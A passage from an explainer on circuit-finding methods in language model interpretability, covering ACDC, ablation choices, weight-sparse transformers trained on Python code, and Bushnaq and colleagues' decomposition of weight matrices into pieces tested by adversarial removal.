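The researchers scored each method on how well it recovered circuits people had worked out by hand. ACDC beat both altered subnetwork probing and a method that ranks attention heads on three of the five circuits, but no method was reliable. In two tiny models built to run a known program, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros, but did poorly when it used corrupted activity instead. These results don't show how weight masks compare with the other methods, because the altered version of subnetwork probing no longer masks weights.

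Yu and colleagues object to using corrupted activity because it is so similar to normal activity. On the names task, the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so a "removed" connection still carries nearly all the information it carried about the sentence as a whole. But the corrupted prompt leaves out the information that determines the answer, so corrupted activity works well for finding the parts that distinguish one answer from another. Zeros are better for finding what the model needs to do the task at all, but they disrupt components that depend on normal input.

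The measured overlap between circuits depends on the training objective. Chen and colleagues trained masks over GPT-2's connections for the names task with several random seeds. The lowest IoU between any two circuits was 0.34 with the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, but 0.064 with a loss on the task alone. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from connections that help reproduce probabilities for irrelevant words.

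### Training a model with few weights

Masks on ordinary models leave circuits that are too large for a person to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers instead trained sparse GPT-2-style models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then trained a mask over neurons and other internal channels, and fixed the removed ones at their average activity.

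At the same task loss, circuits in sparse models had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference arises because the researchers mask neurons and channels, then count every non-zero weight between the ones they keep. If 50 channels feed 50 neurons, a dense model can have 2,500 connections between them even if the task needs only a few. A mask over individual weights might have removed most of these connections, and the researchers say that masking connections directly would be better.

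However, the circuits are small enough to interpret. The circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has a total of 12 channels and neurons and 9 connections. An early feedforward block produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second to the end of the string.

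Removing these circuits severely impaired the models, but a successful prediction about one circuit is better evidence that the researchers understood it. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, another model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. The unpruned model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability, although no loss had rewarded such mistakes.

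Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them to reach the level of the best current models. They therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one by training translations between their internal activity. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

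### Masks over pieces of weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the ordinary model but stop treating single weights as its parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{u}_c\, \vec{v}_c^{\,\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in its input, $\vec{v}_c$, and adds one pattern, $\vec{u}_c$, to the output. A single weight can belong to several pieces. If a weight of 0.5 is the sum of 0.3 used for addition and 0.2 used for multiplication, a binary weight mask can only mark the whole weight as shared, while this method could separate the two parts.

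The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, and on any given input the model should need as few of them as possible. The mask therefore changes from input to input. Most of the methods in earlier experiments would test it by removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Bushnaq and colleagues demand much more. If $S$ is the set of needed pieces for input $x$, and $\theta_c$ stands for piece $c$, then

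$$f\Bigl(x;\; \sum_{c \in S} \theta_c + \sum_{c \notin S} r_c\, \theta_c\Bigr) \approx f(x; \theta) \quad \text{for every choice of } r_c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Removing all the apparently unneeded pieces at once tests only the case where every $r_c$ is zero. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same unit. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded. The stricter test also covers removing only one, which shifts the unit by 5, so it rejects a set $S$ that leaves both out.

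No one can check every combination of removed pieces, so an earlier version of the method tried random ones, which tend to miss the worst cases. For example, if 50 of 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each add 1 to a unit and the other 50 each subtract 1, removing each piece with a probability of one half typically shifts the total by about 5. Removing exactly the 50 positive pieces shifts it by 50. The 2026 method searches for such harmful combinations during training and trains the pieces to withstand them.

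Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. If one input needs the set $S_1$ and another needs $S_2$, a model with both sets must still handle both inputs, because each set only adds extra pieces for the other input. Ordinary masks have no such guarantee, so merging a mask for addition with a mask for multiplication could break both operations if the weights from one interfere with the other.

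Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, many pieces extended over several heads, so masks over whole heads would have split them. Robustness to removals was part of the training loss, so it calls for the same caution as a completeness term. As more independent evidence, they rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the predictions changed as intended.

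Even the adversarial test can't always identify a unique mechanism. If two pieces each supply enough signal to switch a unit fully on, either one can count as needed while the other varies freely without changing the output.
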